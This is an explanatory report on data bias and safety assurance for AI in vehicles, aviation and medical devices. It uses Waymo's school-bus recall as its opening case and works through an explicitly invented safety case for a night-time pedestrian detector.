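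Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo, the feature caused this problem only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

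Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet had received the release. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. They updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and the company reported a recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

Outside observers also played a large part. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) says that a media report of a single incident prompted the agency's investigation. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras on the school buses. A contractor filters the recordings before the school district's police decide which show a violation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Because these cameras don't depend on the car, they can capture violations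 that the car doesn't record because it failed to recognize the stop signal.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. The bus cameras then recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more on 25 March 2026.

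In the 12 January violation, the car initially handled its uncertainty well. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. When a system refers cases to people, engineers therefore have to measure those people's error rate too.

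The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after the update, but it may still have lowered the rate, because most cars had the faulty release for only about two months and by November had used the updated software for a year. A fair comparison requires the number of stopped school buses that the cars encountered in each period, which NHTSA had asked Waymo to supply.

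Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Its safety chief says the fleet meets thousands of school buses a week, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). If the encounters were independent, 15 weeks without a violation at 2,000 encounters a week would support a claim of at most one violation in 10,000 encounters. But an absence of citations is weaker evidence than an absence of violations, because a violation may not lead to a citation. The first known case, in September 2025, did not.

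The public record does not yet establish that biased data caused the violations. Waymo attributes the recall to a change in prediction that interacted badly with an existing feature. This may not explain every case, since Blad reports nine violations in Atlanta, counted from May 2025, three months before the release. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* quotes Waymo as saying it had worked with the school district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo might have done this because its training data contained too few kinds of bus lights, but it could equally have wanted the data for testing. Investigators could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the cars recognized the signals in each incident and how often similar lights appeared in the training data.

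## What standards and regulators require, and how a safety case uses it

Standards bodies and regulators tell developers of cars, aircraft and medical devices to look for bias in their data, but mostly let developers set the acceptable miss rate for each slice. Developers defend the rates they choose in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Few of the texts written for AI are binding yet. The newest is prEN 18283, a draft European standard on managing bias, which the German standards body DIN lists for November 2026.

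| Text | Field | Published | Binding in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | December 2024 | No |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Aviation in the EU | March 2024 | No, but the regulator can apply it to a single project |
| Proposal NPA 2025-07 | Aviation in the EU | November 2025 | No |
| Guidance on AI-enabled device software | Medical devices in the US | January 2025, as a draft | No |
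| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | High-risk AI systems in the EU | 2024 | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias in AI systems | November 2026, as a draft | No |

### Road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to parts of a vehicle that use AI. It is voluntary for carmakers unless a contract or regulation requires it. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly, so it offers principles for a "project-specific assurance argument" instead.

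Anyone who claims to follow the specification still has firm duties. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates them for the British standards body BSI and applies them to a stop-sign detector. Engineers must analyse their datasets for insufficiencies that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, and find the causes. They must then write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate these insufficiencies, and link those requirements to the safety requirements. Every verification test case needs a pass criterion, and the tests must adequately cover the component's specified inputs. If the component meets its requirements for only some of those inputs, for example if a detector works on lit roads but not on unlit ones, engineers must report this to the team responsible for the vehicle.

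The stop-sign example shows how hard it is to turn a safety requirement into a test. The detector must find stop signs in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 m. Hawkins combines this with limits on false alarms and position errors into a single requirement, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, and notes that developers must justify the threshold. They would struggle to do so, because a detector that finds 90% of the signs, with perfect boxes and no false alarms, has an mAP of 0.90 but misses twice as many frames as the safety requirement allows.

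The detector must also reach this score across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction. The levels of these six factors form 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every viable one. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind on average, so most kinds would have fewer images than there are combinations. Hawkins fills gaps such as heavy rain with synthetic images, so the evidence about rain depends partly on how closely the generated rain resembles real rain.

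The images come from Germany, although the car is meant for British roads. The developers in the example remove signs that Britain doesn't use, but this doesn't show that the remaining images look like British streets. The best traffic-sign network in the 2026 verification competition, for instance, did much worse on Chinese images than on German ones. In Hawkins, though, people who took no part in development create the verification data and add combinations that are hard for human drivers, which is a strong safeguard.

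### Aviation

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, can refer to its concept paper in individual certification projects, although the paper is not definitive guidance. Applicants should collect data that match the operating conditions, check that the data are complete and representative, and keep the test set separate. They should also look for errors and bias from sources such as using a different camera in operation than in data collection, relying on a single source of data, removing supposed outliers, or annotation. EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into boxes and counting the cases in each. Based on its MLEAP trials, it expects most assessments to need expert judgement as well.

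Several objectives address problems beyond the choice of data. Applicants should assess how pruning and quantization affect the model, and whether training gives stable results when the random starting point changes. If they correct the data or training after seeing the test results, they may need a new test set.

EASA also wants applicants to give a numerical bound on how much worse the model could do in operation than in development. One such bound from statistical learning theory is

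gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n]

where n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the patterns that the type of model can fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With d at one million, ten million images and δ at 5%, the error rate in operation could be up to 55 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing this to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and points to others that depend on a large test set. All of them assume that the data come from the same distribution as operation, so none can reveal a biased dataset.

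EASA's formal rules are still proposals. NPA 2025-07 is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026), and EASA describes it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency wants training, validation and test data to represent the operating conditions accurately, and it would initially limit how critical a function AI may perform. It would also forbid certified systems from learning in operation, so that every update goes through a controlled change process.

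A further proposal will connect these general rules to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency planned it for 2026. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described it as still to come, and EASA had yet to respond to comments on the original proposal. EASA appears to have made no announcement since. The agency has also drafted a third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

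### Medical devices

Manufacturers need the FDA's authorization to sell most AI-enabled medical devices in the United States. The agency's guidance describes the evidence it would like to see but isn't legally binding. The current draft recommends that manufacturers provide results for subgroups of patients and for different sites and equipment.

Manufacturers rarely publish results for separate patient groups. In the review that Bissoto and colleagues cited, only a small minority of medical devices had published results by age or information on race. Such reviews usually rely on public summaries, so the FDA may have seen results that the manufacturers didn't publish. A hospital choosing a device can't see those results, so it has to test the device on its own patients to learn whether it works for them.

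### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also account for the geographical and behavioural setting in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and developers must declare that level in the instructions for use. Neither article sets a numerical threshold. Article 13 requires the instructions to name known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, such as fog for a camera, and to give performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate".

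The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These dates apply even if the supporting standards are late. A system already on the market by its date is generally exempt until somebody significantly changes its design. A biased model could therefore stay in use for years without meeting Article 10, and retraining it to remove the bias might count as such a change and bring it under the Act.

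Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act do not apply directly to cars and aircraft. EU lawmakers must instead take the requirements into account when they write rules under vehicle and aviation law, which is why EASA is drafting its own AI rules.

Developers will be able to use European standards to show that they comply with the Act. Once the European Commission has formally recognized a finished standard, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. prEN 18283 is still a draft, so it gives no such protection and its contents may change.

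### Discrimination and safety performance

Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, quotes Article 10, which requires developers to look for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A developer who reads "bias" only as discrimination could meet part of these requirements and still overlook a dangerous weakness, such as poor detection in fog.

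ISO/PAS 8800 is concerned with safety, so unequal performance matters there when it can lead to a hazard. The FDA's draft covers both meanings.

EASA uses "bias" in three ways. It treats unwanted bias in data as part of technical assurance, and "unfair bias" as part of a separate ethics assessment. In its sections on training, the concept paper also uses "bias" in a statistical sense, for a model too simple to fit its data, and measures it by the average error on the training set. A detector could have a low average error and still miss most people in dark clothes if the training set contains few of them.

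### A safety case for the night-time detector

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a pattern for arguing that a learned component is safe. It has six stages, each with its own evidence and part of the argument. Hawkins follows much the same steps for the stop-sign detector. The invented case below applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector.

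The developers want to claim the detector is safe enough for night driving at up to 50 km/h. Their hazard analysis allows the car to fail to brake for at most one in 10,000 pedestrians in its path. A lidar-based backup catches 99% of the people the detector misses, so the detector may miss up to 1% of pedestrians. For children, the developers set a stricter limit of 0.5%. The detector misses a person if it hasn't confirmed them by the time the car must start braking, so each encounter counts once, however many frames it contains.

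| Stage | Evidence | Assumption | How bias could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hazard analysis and tests of the backup | The backup catches 99% of misses at night | Most of the misses used to test it happened by day |
| Requirements | A miss-rate limit for each slice | The list includes every important slice | Nobody listed wheelchair users |
| Data | Counts for each slice, and labels checked against lidar | The recordings resemble later driving | The fleet saved only drives with hard braking |
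| Learning | Several retrained copies do equally well in each slice | The copies recognize people | All of them rely on the stripes of crossings |
| Verification | New encounters recorded and labelled by a separate team | These encounters are as difficult as real ones | The team drove the same well-lit streets |
| Deployment | Tests on the car's own computer, then monitoring | Monitoring reveals misses | The car doesn't record people it never detects |

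The separate team then tests the finished detector. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate in each slice.

| Slice | Share of night encounters | Limit | Misses in the test | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, lit roads | 70% | 1% | 3 of 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Children, lit roads | 10% | 0.5% | 0 of 600 | 0.5% |
| Adults in light clothes, unlit roads | 12% | 1% | 1 of 600 | 0.8% |
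| Adults in dark clothes, unlit roads | 6% | 1% | 4 of 300 | 3.0% |
| Children, unlit roads | 2% | 0.5% | 0 of 40 | 7.2% |

Weighted by how often each slice occurs, the measured miss rate is about 0.3%, well below 1%. But the developers can't make the claim for all night driving. The detector missed too many adults in dark clothes, and 40 encounters with children on unlit roads are far too few to support a limit of 0.5%. The detector did meet the limit for adults in light clothes on unlit roads, but the developers can't restrict the claim to them, because the car could encounter other pedestrians on the same roads.

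The developers therefore limit the claim to lit roads, which the car can identify from a map and its light sensor. They can argue that the detector misses at most 1% of adults and 0.5% of children on these roads, with at least 90% confidence that both figures hold. They also have to show that the car reliably stays off unlit roads, including when a street light fails.

The backup is a weaker part of this argument. If the detector misses 1% of people at night and the backup catches only 95% of those, the car would fail to brake for five people in 10,000, five times the limit. To show that the backup catches 99%, the developers would need about 300 real detector misses, all caught by the backup. Collecting those takes about 100,000 encounters at a miss rate of 0.3%. The backup becomes harder to test as the detector improves and misses fewer people, so developers may have to stage the most difficult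 encounters on a closed track and argue that these resemble the misses on the road.

The safety case should also record the doubts the developers couldn't resolve. If the test included no wheelchair users, the developers can't assume that the detector's results for adults apply to them. They have to test the detector on wheelchair users, add another safeguard or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

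### Numerical limits or a justified process

Some people want a fixed maximum miss rate for each condition, while others want developers to justify how they collected data, trained the model and tested it. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. That position leans towards a fixed limit, because aviation engineers usually design conventional systems to a maximum probability for each type of failure.

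The main argument for fixed limits is that a developer can fail to meet them. In the example, 40 encounters without a miss are clearly too few to show that the miss rate is within a limit of 0.5%. Without a fixed limit, they might look like a reasonable effort, since children on unlit roads are hard to find at night. Fixed limits also let buyers and regulators compare products, and they stop a developer from offsetting a high miss rate for children with a low one for adults.

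Supporters of a justified process reply that no single table of limits can cover every use of AI, which is ISO's reason for not setting detailed requirements. A limit that suits a delivery robot at walking pace could be far too lax for a car. Testing many small slices also takes a lot of data. If Hawkins's developers wanted 300 independent encounters for each of the 1,728 combinations, they would need 518,400 encounters with stop signs alone. Leaked data or missing labels can also make a measured rate wrong, and an assessor finds these problems by examining how the developers produced the rate.

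A regulator's limit achieves little if developers can choose the slices it applies to. If the developers in the example merged all adults into one slice, they would have eight misses in 1,900 encounters and an upper bound of 0.8%. Adults in dark clothes on unlit roads would then pass with everyone else, although the upper bound for them alone is 3%.

Developers can follow every step of a documented process and still build a poor detector. They can analyse their dataset, write requirements for it and trace each one, as ISO/PAS 8800 requires, and still set the target too low. The stop-sign example sets its target too low, at an mAP of 0.90.

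ISO allows for both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and has a section on their roles. The most convincing arrangement would require developers to publish every slice they identify and state a limit for each, but let each project choose the values. Regulators could specify a few slices themselves, such as children and unlit roads, where experience already shows a risk. Process evidence would then support the measured rates without replacing them.

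### What an independent assessor can check

An assessor with access to the safety case can check much of it directly. They can recalculate the bounds, trace each data requirement to a hazard, and confirm that the test results belong to the current versions of the model and dataset. If they also have access to the images, they can search for near copies in the training and test sets and pay other annotators to label a random sample from scratch.

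They can also run the detector on encounters they have collected themselves. If it really misses 5% of adults on lit roads, it has about a 95% chance of missing at least one in 60 independent encounters. A test this small can't confirm a limit of 1%, but it can show that the developers' figure is badly wrong.

Other parts of the case depend on the developer's own data. For example, the developer's fleet records may be the only source for how often its cars encounter children at night. An assessor who receives a cleaned dataset can't tell which recordings were deleted as outliers. The assessor also can't tell how many versions of the model the team tried on the test set unless the team kept a log. EASA addresses part of this problem by expecting applicants to trace each dataset back to its source and make every operation on it reproducible.

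Automatic labels need a similar check. EASA proposes that a tool should be qualified if people rely on its output for safety without fully verifying that output independently. A model that labels pedestrians for the test set could fall under this proposal.

Regulators can reduce their dependence on developers by securing access early. EASA advises aviation authorities to ask what documents, test evidence and audit access they need, and which questions require an independent assessment. For cars, regulators could also use records from outside the vehicle, such as police reports or footage from the school-bus cameras that recorded Waymo's violations in Austin, although these cover only some places and situations.
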